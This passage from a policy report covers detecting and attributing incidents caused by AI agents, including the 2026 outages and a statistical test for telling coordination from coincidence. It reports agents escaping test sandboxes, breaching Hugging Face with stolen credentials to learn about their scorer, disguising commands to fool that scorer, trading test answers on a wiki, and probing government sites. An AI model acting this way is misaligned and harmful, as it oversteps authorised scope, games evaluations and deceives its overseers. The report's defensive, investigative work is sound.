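Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking sandbox escapes reliably catch this behaviour, and that the cyber filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents. Those filters are little use in a hacking test, however, because they block the task itself. A government trying to monitor its own security teams' agents would face the same problem, because their normal work looks like an attack.

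In 2026, OpenAI's reasoning monitors were concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents and covered research and testing much less. OpenAI now plans to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check for signs of behavior such as deception, data theft and sabotage, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result. The most serious alerts will page somebody at any hour. If the responders cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

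The rule about pausing may be more useful than the extra monitors. The rule would have required OpenAI's staff to stop the test in June unless they could dismiss the alert that led them to the message board.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company expanded the monitoring system after learning what the agents had done. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen.

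These plans cover joint action only briefly. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The published plan does not explain how a monitor would recognise coordination when each run looks harmless alone. OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of its newest model, Astra, is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, monitoring will have to rely more on logs of networks, credentials and shared storage.

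### Agent identifiers and shared warnings

Linking records would be easier if every action carried the name of the agent responsible. Most existing identifiers instead name an account, a key or a machine. For example, the agents shared a login to OpenAI's software store, so the login did not distinguish one agent from another. OpenAI removed it from new work in early July. In AISI's case, by contrast, one agent operated two accounts.

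A useful identifier would name the instance, the model and the organisation running it, and carry a cryptographic signature that others could check. Operators can already do something like this inside their own systems by giving each agent separate credentials. Identifiers that work between organisations are still largely a proposal. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. The attackers in July entered Hugging Face with other people's logins, so even a good standard would not have identified them. It might have helped indirectly if Hugging Face could have treated automated activity without a valid identifier as suspicious.

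Companies shared warning signs ad hoc in 2026. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, but only as a customer worried about its own data. For three days the two companies were in touch without knowing they were dealing with the same agents. If Hugging Face had been able to check the network names and accounts in its logs with the main AI developers, the two companies might have realised this sooner.

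Public disclosure worked surprisingly well. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found breaches that had gone unnoticed since the spring. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally through independent researchers. If the logs used common definitions, an analyst could see whether the same behaviour was appearing in several places at once.

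### What governments see for themselves

A government can monitor its own networks and accounts, and the agents its departments run. It sees attacks on its own systems as a victim, as Hugging Face did, and hears from other victims who go to the police. It also gets first-hand evidence from its own institutes' tests. The British government could examine all 122 runs in the AISI case, whereas the message board at OpenAI was in use for more than two months before the company disclosed the incident.

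Governments depend on AI developers for information about nearly everything that happens inside those companies, including tests of unreleased models, the raw reasoning of models the developer hosts, and patterns that appear only when data from many customers is compared. This dependence is partly reversed when a department runs a model on systems closed to the developer, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The department then holds records the developer cannot see, and if it does not check them, nobody else will notice a problem.

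Governments could improve their monitoring most easily by pooling records of refusals. Each agency now sees only its own failed requests. If agencies shared a few details of each refusal, such as the time, model version, type of task and wording of the answer, an analyst could see whether refusals began everywhere at once or spread from one office to another. This would require no access to a company's internal systems.

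Legal deadlines for reporting incidents cannot close the remaining gap, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic did not know about the January breach until August, and requiring it to report within a day of discovery would not have revealed the breach any sooner.

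## Telling coordination from coincidence, common faults and outside attack

A government that pools its records will often find several failures in the same week, and most of these clusters will not be caused by agents working together. If investigators list the rival explanations at the start and decide what evidence would rule out each one, they are less likely to settle on the first that fits.

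### Six explanations for failures that arrive together

| Explanation | Traces to expect | Test that would exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated faults | Separate causes with separate histories, and no more failures than chance could plausibly produce | Investigators verify one cause, or one link, behind several of the failures |
| A shared component, such as a network or database | Only systems that depend on the component fail, and they recover when engineers repair it | Systems that do not use the component fail in the same way |
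| A shared model or update | Every affected system has the same version, including those with no connection to the others | The affected systems have different versions, or the same version works normally on the same inputs |
| A human attacker | Stolen passwords, commands from outside, and targets that suit somebody's purpose | Complete and untampered access records contain no outside commands, and engineers can reproduce the failure without any |
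| An instruction spreading between systems | The same text, or versions of it, in each affected agent's memory or files before it failed | Agents failed before they read the text, or still fail after engineers delete it |
| The agents' own coordination | Messages or visible actions by some agents, followed by changes in what others do | Agents behave the same way when they run alone and have reason to believe they are alone |

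Suppose AI agents that process pension claims stop working in five regional offices in one week. A sixth office uses the same model with a different records database, and its agents are still working. The five offices' database is now the main suspected cause, and engineers can check by connecting one of the stalled agents to the sixth office's database. If the agent still stalls, the original database is not the cause, or not the only one.

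The engineers can then give the same claims to a fresh copy of the model that has no stored notes and no link to other agents. If the copy also stops, the agents could have stalled without influencing each other. If it works normally, the engineers can restore the notes and messages one at a time until the stalling returns. They have to repeat each run many times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Forty stalls in 50 runs with a certain note, and two in 50 without it, would be strong evidence that the note contributes to the stalling, but it would not show who wrote the note or why.

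An outside attack is the hardest explanation to exclude. An intruder with a valid password looks like a member of staff, and a lack of suspicious traces is weak evidence if nobody kept the logs. More than one explanation can also be true, as in the Five Eyes agencies' scenario of a real fault followed by an attack.

### How often chance produces a cluster

Imagine that major outages strike a country at random, at an average rate of two a week. A five-day period then contains 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events, gives the probability of exactly k outages when the average is λ:

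P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 1.43, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four outages are about 0.240, 0.342, 0.245, 0.116 and 0.042. They add up to about 0.985, so the probability of five or more is about 1.5 per cent.

Chance alone would produce about one such cluster a year, because a year divides into 73 five-day periods (73 × 0.0154 ≈ 1.1). Clusters are even easier to find if somebody chooses the period after seeing the outages, because the five days can then start at any moment.

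The assumed rate of two a week can be compared with real figures from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services that have stopped working. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, interviewed Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, after the run of American outages in November 2026. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, which happens a little more than once a week on average. The week of the November run had four. In the previous year, only Christmas week and one week in June had more. "I think this looks like a bit of a coincidence," Giles said.

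At 1.1 large outages a week, the Poisson formula predicts a week with five or more only once every three or four years, yet one year had two such weeks. This suggests that harmless clusters are more common than the formula predicts, perhaps because busy periods such as Christmas strain many services at once.

The answer also depends on which failures people count. *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (Sellers, 2026) lists about eight failures in six days, but that count includes a hotel chain's website. Downdetector flags 16 American services on a typical day, so anyone who loosens the criteria after the event can make a long list. Investigators should decide what qualifies as a major outage before they start counting.

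One fault can also appear on the list several times. When JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, complaints about Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the payment service Zelle also rose. Bank of America and Zelle said their systems were working normally, according to NDTV's *JP Morgan Resolves "Technical Issue" That Delayed Customers' Transactions*. JPMorgan said the problem affected other banks only in their transactions with it. A customer who saw all four names on Downdetector could easily have counted four failures.

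### How much a cluster should change an investigator's mind

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from a cluster of incidents with what they believed beforehand. They multiply the prior odds of an explanation by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. If the prior odds of coordination are 1 to 1,000 and the evidence is 50 times more probable under coordination, the new odds are 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20. Coordination is then much more plausible than before, but at a probability of about 5 per cent it is still very probably not the explanation.

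Timing alone cannot provide much stronger evidence than this. In the Poisson example, chance produces a cluster in 1.5 per cent of five-day periods. Even if coordination always produced a cluster, one would be only about 65 times more likely under coordination than under chance, which would raise the odds to about 1 to 15.

The true figure should be lower, because shared faults produce clusters too. Suppose that, of 1,000 five-day periods, 979 have only unrelated faults, 20 have a serious shared fault and one has coordination, and that the last 21 all produce a cluster. About 15 of the 979 also produce one, so there are about 36 periods with a cluster. Only one of these has coordination, while 20 have a shared fault. When an investigator sees a cluster, the probability of coordination is therefore under 3 per cent, and a shared fault is the most likely explanation.

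These results depend heavily on the prior odds, and nobody has a good estimate of those. An official who starts with odds of 1 to 100 and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 50 ends up with odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Two reasonable people could therefore look at the same cluster and disagree about whether to raise an alarm.

Better evidence reduces the disagreement. Suppose investigators found a message in which one agent asked others to stop work, and the agents that read it then stopped while similar agents that had not read it carried on. They might judge this 10,000 times more likely with coordination than without it, which would move even the sceptic's odds to 10 to 1 in favour of coordination. Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only when the pieces are independent, so five news stories that repeat one anonymous source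 should count once.

### Agreement and parallel conduct in antitrust law

Courts have long decided whether firms that act alike have agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies only when there is an agreement. Firms do not break it merely by acting alike, even when each is watching the others. Lawyers call this "parallel conduct", and call the additional facts that allow a court to infer an agreement "plus factors".

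In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore sued the major film distributors for conspiracy after they all refused to supply it with new releases. Each distributor had its own commercial reason to prefer the city's larger downtown cinemas. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that there had been no conspiracy, because matching refusals are not enough to prove one.

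The Court had reached the opposite result in 1939, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight distributors, demanding restrictions on the cinemas that showed their films later. The letter listed all eight names, so each distributor could see that its competitors had received the same demand. Any distributor that complied alone risked losing business from those cinemas, so complying made sense mainly if the others did too. The Court accepted these facts as enough to infer an agreement, without direct proof that the distributors had talked to one another.

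American courts have no single list of plus factors, but the usual ones include a motive to conspire, contacts between the firms, and conduct that would harm a firm if it acted alone. Courts also consider whether the market makes collusion easy, for example because it has few sellers and nearly identical products. The evidence as a whole must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

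Looking for evidence of contact also works well with AI agents, because an operator may have every message its agents exchanged, whereas cartel members can meet without leaving a record. The 1939 letter also suggests checking what each agent could see of the others' situation. A note in a shared file that asks all readers to decline a task is more suspicious if each agent can also see that others have read it and agreed.

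Conduct against self-interest is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent's interests are less clear than a company's. The closest equivalent is an action that damages the agent's own task unless others join in. In the July attack, for example, some agents considered ending their own runs so that the group could learn something. But a model trained to refuse certain work will also damage its own task, even when it acts alone. Investigators can run a copy of the agent without the others to see what it does, an option courts lack because nobody can rerun a company's decision without its competitors.

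Courts treat similar products as a condition that makes collusion easier. With AI agents, similarity is more a reason to doubt that matching behavior was coordinated, because copies of one model often behave alike without any contact.

The law's purpose is different too, since it requires an agreement because it punishes people for making one. It generally leaves tacit coordination alone, so the pricing agents that kept prices high by responding to each other's cuts might escape Section 1. A government that needs its pension payments restarted has to deal with tacit coordination as well, and it cannot wait for the quality of evidence that a court would require.

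### Microsoft and the aviation regulator, 12–13 November 2026

The American outages of November 2026 are a good test of the method because the public at first had little evidence except the timing. Microsoft's email failed on 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country the next day. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines both had failures on 16 November.

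Microsoft has given the most detailed explanation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* summarises Microsoft's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft began deploying a fix that introduced a software defect into a networking gateway. The defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic safety measure moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. When American use peaked, the defect made servers stop responding, and their traffic overloaded the remaining servers. More than 80 per cent were unresponsive in less than two hours.

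Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines. Investigators who looked only for updates installed that week would also have missed it. An improbable combination of conditions is weak evidence of a plot, because a system with thousands of parts has many possible unlucky combinations. In this case, each of the three conditions was manageable without the others.

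During the same outage, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that link their AI assistants to Microsoft's email. The shared component was Microsoft's mail service, and the failure required no change to either company's model. A ministry that used both assistants could have seen them fail to read its mail on the same afternoon, which might have alarmed someone worried about joint refusal.

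Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Investigators traced the trouble to a new router that a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing in El Dorado, Arkansas. Outlook India reports that the installation generated about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded the network. This resembles a common kind of attack, in which someone floods a system with requests, but an attack is much less likely given that the flood came from the FAA's own equipment.

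The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, which flooded a backup copper line with signals. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford also recalled a router failure in November 2009 that had disrupted the airspace without a national grounding.

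The parties still disagree over who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the configuration was wrong and that nobody had monitored the network adequately. He also said L3Harris had not handed over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The company disputes this. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor. The outcome could change who pays, but in all these accounts the trouble started in the FAA's own network equipment.

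Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation failed when 68 earlier ones had not. A failure after 68 successes is weak evidence of foul play. If one installation in a hundred failed, the chance of completing 68 without a failure would be about even (0.99^68 ≈ 0.505).

### JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines, 16 November 2026

Much less is public about the failures at JPMorgan and United on 16 November, and neither company appears to have published a technical report comparable to Microsoft's. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises and said the problem was "not cyber-related" and "not a systemic issue", according to AP's *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). United's departures stopped for about an hour and 40 minutes, and pilots reported trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's final weight. United said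 it had no indication of a cybersecurity problem.

Outsiders have to rely on brief statements from these two companies, which have an interest in calming their customers. The statements could be accurate and still leave out a shared supplier or a rushed update. Unrelated faults remain the best explanation, but the evidence for them is weaker than in the Microsoft and FAA cases.

### What the Homeland Security secretary said

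Markwayne Mullin made three claims in his remarks to the Fox News host Sean Hannity on the evening of 16 November. Later coverage often did not distinguish between them.

Mullin relayed CISA's view that its staff had seen no traffic suggesting a cyber attack and that the incidents were "all individually unrelated", and added, "I can tell you with 98% certainty, we're not seeing a cyber attack." He also passed on an unnamed technology contact's theory that "it's the SI", the administration's term for AI, and that self-repairing programs were overwhelming older systems. He said the theory "kind of makes sense to me", but also that only what this contact had told him pointed to a connection, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

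The 98 per cent figure was only the probability that there had been no attack. It was not an estimate of how likely the AI theory was, because self-repairing software that overloads an old system would be a fault, not an attack. IBTimes UK points out that Mullin did not explain how he reached the number. Taken literally, it leaves a one-in-fifty chance that somebody was attacking American banks and airspace, which is high enough to justify much more investigation.

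News coverage added to the confusion. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) makes a stronger claim than anything Mullin is quoted as saying. IBTimes UK reported him as saying that officials were "seeing the footprints" going in and out, which would suggest a break-in. Hindustan Times and Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) both reported him as saying that officials were not seeing them. The second version is probably correct because it fits the rest of his argument, and an analyst who had only the first would then have started from the wrong evidence.

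Two days later, Mullin repeated the 98 per cent figure to a House committee and said his department had seen nothing to indicate the outages were related. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The FBI's deputy director also reported no sign of malicious activity, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. None of them endorsed the contact's theory, though Clayton said faster computing was putting new demands on old government systems.

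### Testing the theories of a connection

If the contact's theory were right, investigators should find a program that had altered code in each affected system shortly before it failed. No finding made public by 2 December identifies one. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement carried by Fox 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*.

Townhall called the theory "especially convincing" for the FAA because the agency had announced a large expansion of SMART, an AI planning tool, three days before the ground stop. SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help specialists make recommendations to human operators. Officials and the tool's developer said it was not responsible. The argument relied on timing alone, and a large agency has nearly always made some recent change that could be blamed.

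A more serious proposal is that AI contributed indirectly. That autumn, researchers had used AI to find so many software flaws that security specialists spoke of a "Black October". Senator Mark Warner said the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, which were under strain from the pace of repairs. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* that companies were installing fixes too quickly and breaking their own systems. The pressure to install fixes quickly would be a common cause even if the companies shared no software.

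The theory does not fit the two best-documented outages very well. Microsoft's defect dates from July, before the October wave, and the FAA's contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre. Neither explanation mentions an urgent security fix. Downdetector's figures also show large outages becoming rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years, but do not include causes. JPMorgan's bug could still fit, since the bank has not said when or why it entered the system. Testing the theory properly would require comparing how often hurried and ordinary updates cause failures across many companies.

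In Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, argued that "there has to be a connection". He accepted that no public evidence showed one, but thought it nearly impossible for so many large organisations to have the same trouble with a patch in one week. He assumed that they did have the same trouble, but a dormant gateway defect and a badly installed router have little in common except that somebody had changed something. Large organisations change their systems constantly, so this similarity would be present in most weeks.

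### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm can do harm even when no government acts on it. In TechRadar's *Hey, you stuffing cash into your mattress*, a commuter asks about media advice to stockpile water and withdraw cash. An Atlanta resident told Fox 5 that she had already bought supplies. If many people withdrew their cash at once, they could cause the banking trouble they feared.

Governments can add to the damage by shutting down systems that work. If officials had believed the AI theory and ordered agencies to switch off their agents on 17 November, they would have stopped useful work without fixing Microsoft's gateway or the FAA's router. People also learn to ignore frequent alarms. Suppose 20 departments each average two major outages a week, and each raises an alarm when it has five or more in five days. Chance alone would produce about 22 alarms a year across the departments.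 If real coordination happened once a decade, there would be more than 200 false alarms for every real one.

Missed cases can do far more harm, as when OpenAI let its test continue after staff had found the message board. Human sabotage has also been mistaken for ordinary breakdown. Before its discovery in 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speeds while showing the operators normal readings.

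AI agents can also leave misleading records. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that agents in the July attack disguised their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, to fool the scorer. Investigators can check such records against network logs kept by somebody else.

Officials can weigh the two kinds of error with simple arithmetic. If the odds of coordination are 1 to 20, a precaution is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than 20 times the harm it would do in a false alarm. Preserving logs causes very little disruption, so it easily meets this test. Closing a message channel between agents for a day often meets it too. Switching off every agent in a benefits system probably doesn't at those odds, unless people could come to serious harm while investigators gather more evidence. The calculation also favours steps that officials can undo, because a reversible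 mistake does less harm.

Officials' public statements in the meantime also matter. Senator Rick Scott wrote that people felt "they're not getting the whole story" about the November outages, and that he felt the same. After an earlier FAA failure halted departures in January 2023, the White House said there was no evidence of a cyber attack "at this point", and President Biden ordered an investigation, according to SC Magazine's *Cyberattack link to FAA outage dismissed by White House*. The White House told people what officials knew, left the question open and did not offer an untested theory.

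## Attributing an incident to agents, models and people

Once investigators are fairly sure that AI agents took part in an incident, they have to find out whose agents they were and who is answerable for them. They need to establish which machine acted, which instance was using it, which model the instance ran on, who had given the instance instructions, and why it acted as it did. Answering one of these questions often doesn't help them much with the next.

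In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents worked partly from a cloud computer at the hosting company Modal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one of Modal's customers had left an opening that let anyone on the internet run code on it. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as that computer might have blamed the customer, who was also a victim. OpenAI's staff had instructed the agents to solve a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

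*Causal attribution* means finding which agent, step or component caused an outcome. *Principal attribution* means finding which person or organisation authorised an agent's action or is answerable for it. Suppose a council's agent deletes a planning application because a contractor wrote a faulty script. The script caused the loss, but the council may still have to answer to the applicant.

The cause may also lie outside the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviews 164 scholarly works and finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, so replacing the model would not fix them.

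### Where causal attribution breaks down

Missing records are the simplest obstacle to attribution. If ten purchasing agents share one login, the payment log shows that one of them approved a false invoice but not which one.

Even with complete records, investigators may be unable to identify the decisive step, meaning the mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. For example, if one agent misreads a deadline at step 12 of a long job, another copies the wrong date into a letter at step 30, and a third approves the letter at step 55, reasonable reviewers could call any of these steps decisive.

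Some harm comes from a combination of acts that are each harmless alone, so no single step is decisive. In such cases, investigators will not find a culprit by reading the logs more carefully.

### How well automated methods work

The best-known test of automated attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. At publication, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

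Newer scores are somewhat better. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tested the benchmark's three original methods, in which a language model reads the log and judges which agent and step were responsible, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The best scores were 51.1 per cent for the agent and 33.7 per cent for the step, though they came from different methods. An investigator who used the best method for identifying the step would still look at the wrong one about two times in three.

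In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents that did the task review their own work and vote on what went wrong. On 121 of the Who&When cases, the agents identified the right agent by vote 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for a single judge using the same model. Most of these cases involve only three agents, so picking one at random would succeed about 36 per cent of the time.

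Letting the agents share their assessments made the results worse on longer jobs. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, agents voting independently found the planted fault in about 85 per cent of runs with the strongest model. When they read each other's assessments before voting, the figure fell to about 36 per cent. One data feed contained a conspicuous but harmless error, and agents that saw others mention it began to blame the analyst that used the feed. Investigators should therefore question agents separately.

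The method was weakest on the failure most like sabotage. In some runs, an agent whose job was to argue for buying a share undermined the case while appearing to make it. The full method, which includes discussion between the agents, identified that agent in 3 of 51 runs. In a simulated clinic with several faults at once, it found the exact set of faulty components in at most 29 per cent of runs. At this accuracy, the method can help an investigator decide which transcripts to read first, but it is far too unreliable to support an accusation.

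The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, the experts blamed one agent for the decisive mistake while another agent, responsible for checking or directing the others, did nothing about it.

### Three harmless acts and one leak

Counterfactual attribution asks what would have happened without a particular act. Imagine three agents in a tax office:

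- Agent A saves a list of taxpayers' addresses in a temporary folder so that it can print letters.
- Agent B gives an outside contractor access to the folder, which normally holds blank forms.
- Agent C postpones the folder's midnight clean-up because a backup is running.

At 3 a.m. the contractor's computer copies the folder, and the addresses leak.

An investigator can replay the evening three times, leaving out a different act each time. Without A's list there is nothing to leak, without B's change the contractor cannot open the folder, and without C's delay the list is gone by midnight. The leak needs all three acts, so each agent is a cause, and any method that allows only one culprit will give a misleading answer.

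Du and Chen grade such causes with a formula from earlier work by Chockler and Halpern:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of acts the investigator has to change together to prevent the harm, and |W| is the number of other acts that have to stay fixed for the change to work. In the tax office case, changing any one act is enough, so each agent scores 1. If two agents had separately given the contractor access, the investigator would have to remove both grants of access, so each of those two agents would score ½. The scores are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

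The formula does not identify who did wrong, so Du and Chen borrow the four questions of negligence law: what duty applied, whether the agent breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. If the office required approval before anyone opened a folder to outsiders, and B had none, B breached a duty. A and C helped cause the leak but broke no rule.

### What Audita can and cannot do

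Du and Chen's system, Audita, requires agents to sign every message and to list the earlier messages they are acting on. It stores the signed messages and lists in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an incident, it discards acts whose effects never reached the outcome, then replays the rest to test which mattered.

On groups of language models that made mistakes in maths problems, the method's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the best rival method. It made no errors on simulated robot accidents modelled on public accident reports. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named someone every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". An official who asks a chatbot which agent caused an outage may therefore be given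 a name even when no agent was at fault.

Audita's perfect score shows that the software applies its theory of responsibility correctly, but not that a court would agree, because the benchmark's correct answers rest on the same theory. Changing only the rules about what each agent was supposed to do reversed 69.8 per cent of the findings on culpability, so a department that wants usable findings would have to write those rules down before an incident.

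Audita also needs conditions that the July attack did not meet. Its guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. OpenAI's agents shared a login and communicated through a software store that nobody had intended for that use. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, no better than the ordinary judges.

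The computing required also limits the method, because it doubles with each additional suspect act. Du and Chen could handle about eight acts in one second, so 40 acts would take more than 130 years. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, so an investigator would have to narrow the list of suspect acts by other means before using the method.

### Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI

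Three matches linked the attack to OpenAI: two stolen credentials, an account on an outside storage service, and the network name of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI had found the account through a file, stored publicly on the same service, that agents had used in an earlier run.

The two credentials no longer worked because Hugging Face had already replaced them, but the company recognised them as ones its intruder had taken. OpenAI's report says only that this made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, and cites the other two matches as further support.

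Only OpenAI could then work out which model had done what. The research model carried out the main break-in, but one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an attack that had already worked and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. These agents ran without the public version's filters, so their actions are weak evidence of how that version behaves.

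OpenAI's conclusion is credible partly because it was against the company's interest. But outsiders had little chance to check the whole account. Fortune (2026) reports that the independent review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Identifying agents from outside

People outside the AI companies have to work from what agents leave on public websites. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the wiki posts. His group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

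A name alone is poor evidence, because anyone can sign a post as an OpenAI agent. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the agents on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI and may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The researchers' inference seems to have been right in this case, since eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own.

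The evidence about government websites is weaker. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents findings from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The findings draw on records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests. A website that receives a request through such an archive would normally record the archive's address, not the agent's.

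Cable and colleagues found two rudimentary hacking attempts that failed, one on the US Education Department's civil rights data site and the other on Library and Archives Canada. They also found aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. They found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), agents sent the Education Department's site more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. One request contained a command meant to manipulate the site's database. The agents seemed to be looking for the answer to a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark published by Google. This suggests somebody was testing or training the agents, but companies other than Google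 can use the benchmark. Transluce said it does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics are consistent with activity previously attributed to OpenAI.

Some news coverage was less careful. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had confirmed meddling with the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which also relays the New York Times, says OpenAI confirmed the Commerce and SEC incidents and was still investigating the one at Education. The Hindustan Times version is probably correct, because Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) also describes that investigation as continuing. However, Education Week's headline attributes the probing to OpenAI's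 models, while the article says only that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI.

The confirmed acts were less serious than the attempted hack. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that agents used login details they had found online to reach public Census Bureau data held by the Commerce Department. They also posted public SEC data on another website.

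A government could settle the Education case more reliably by asking OpenAI and its competitors to compare the times of the requests with their logs. With 200,000 requests in a day, a match would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Evidence of motive

An agent's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of what information the agent had. It does not always explain why the agent acted. In the July attack, an agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. This shows that the agent had processed that limit, but not how much the limit affected what it did next. Similarly, when Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output resembles human planning, and they do not imply human-like intent.

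A model's reasoning can also show that it acted by mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by the security firm Irregular, in which the invented name of a target happened to match a real web address. The test was connected to the internet because of a set-up error, and the model attacked the real website, believing it was part of the test. The victim's logs would look the same even if the model had known the website was real.

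Rerunning the model under changed conditions is a better test of motive, because it shows whether the stated reason affects what the model does. Of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, 97 cited learning about the scorer or getting access to it as a reason. Investigators could put fresh copies in a sealed replica of the test and tell half of them exactly how the scorer works. If the informed copies mostly left outside systems alone while the others attacked, the stated reason would probably be the real one. If both groups attacked equally often, investigators would need to look for another cause, such as a habit from training.

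Reproducing an incident becomes much harder once a company withdraws the model, as OpenAI did with the research model and those derived from it. A related model is a poor substitute, because later training shapes much of how a model behaves. Since OpenAI isolated the weights instead of deleting them, a supervised rerun should still be possible if the company agrees and can recreate the test.

### Intent in computer-crime law

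After the disclosures about government websites, the economist Dean Baker said "this is criminal activity and is being done for profit", according to Common Dreams. A prosecutor would find that difficult to prove, because the main computer-crime laws depend on what a person knew or intended. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

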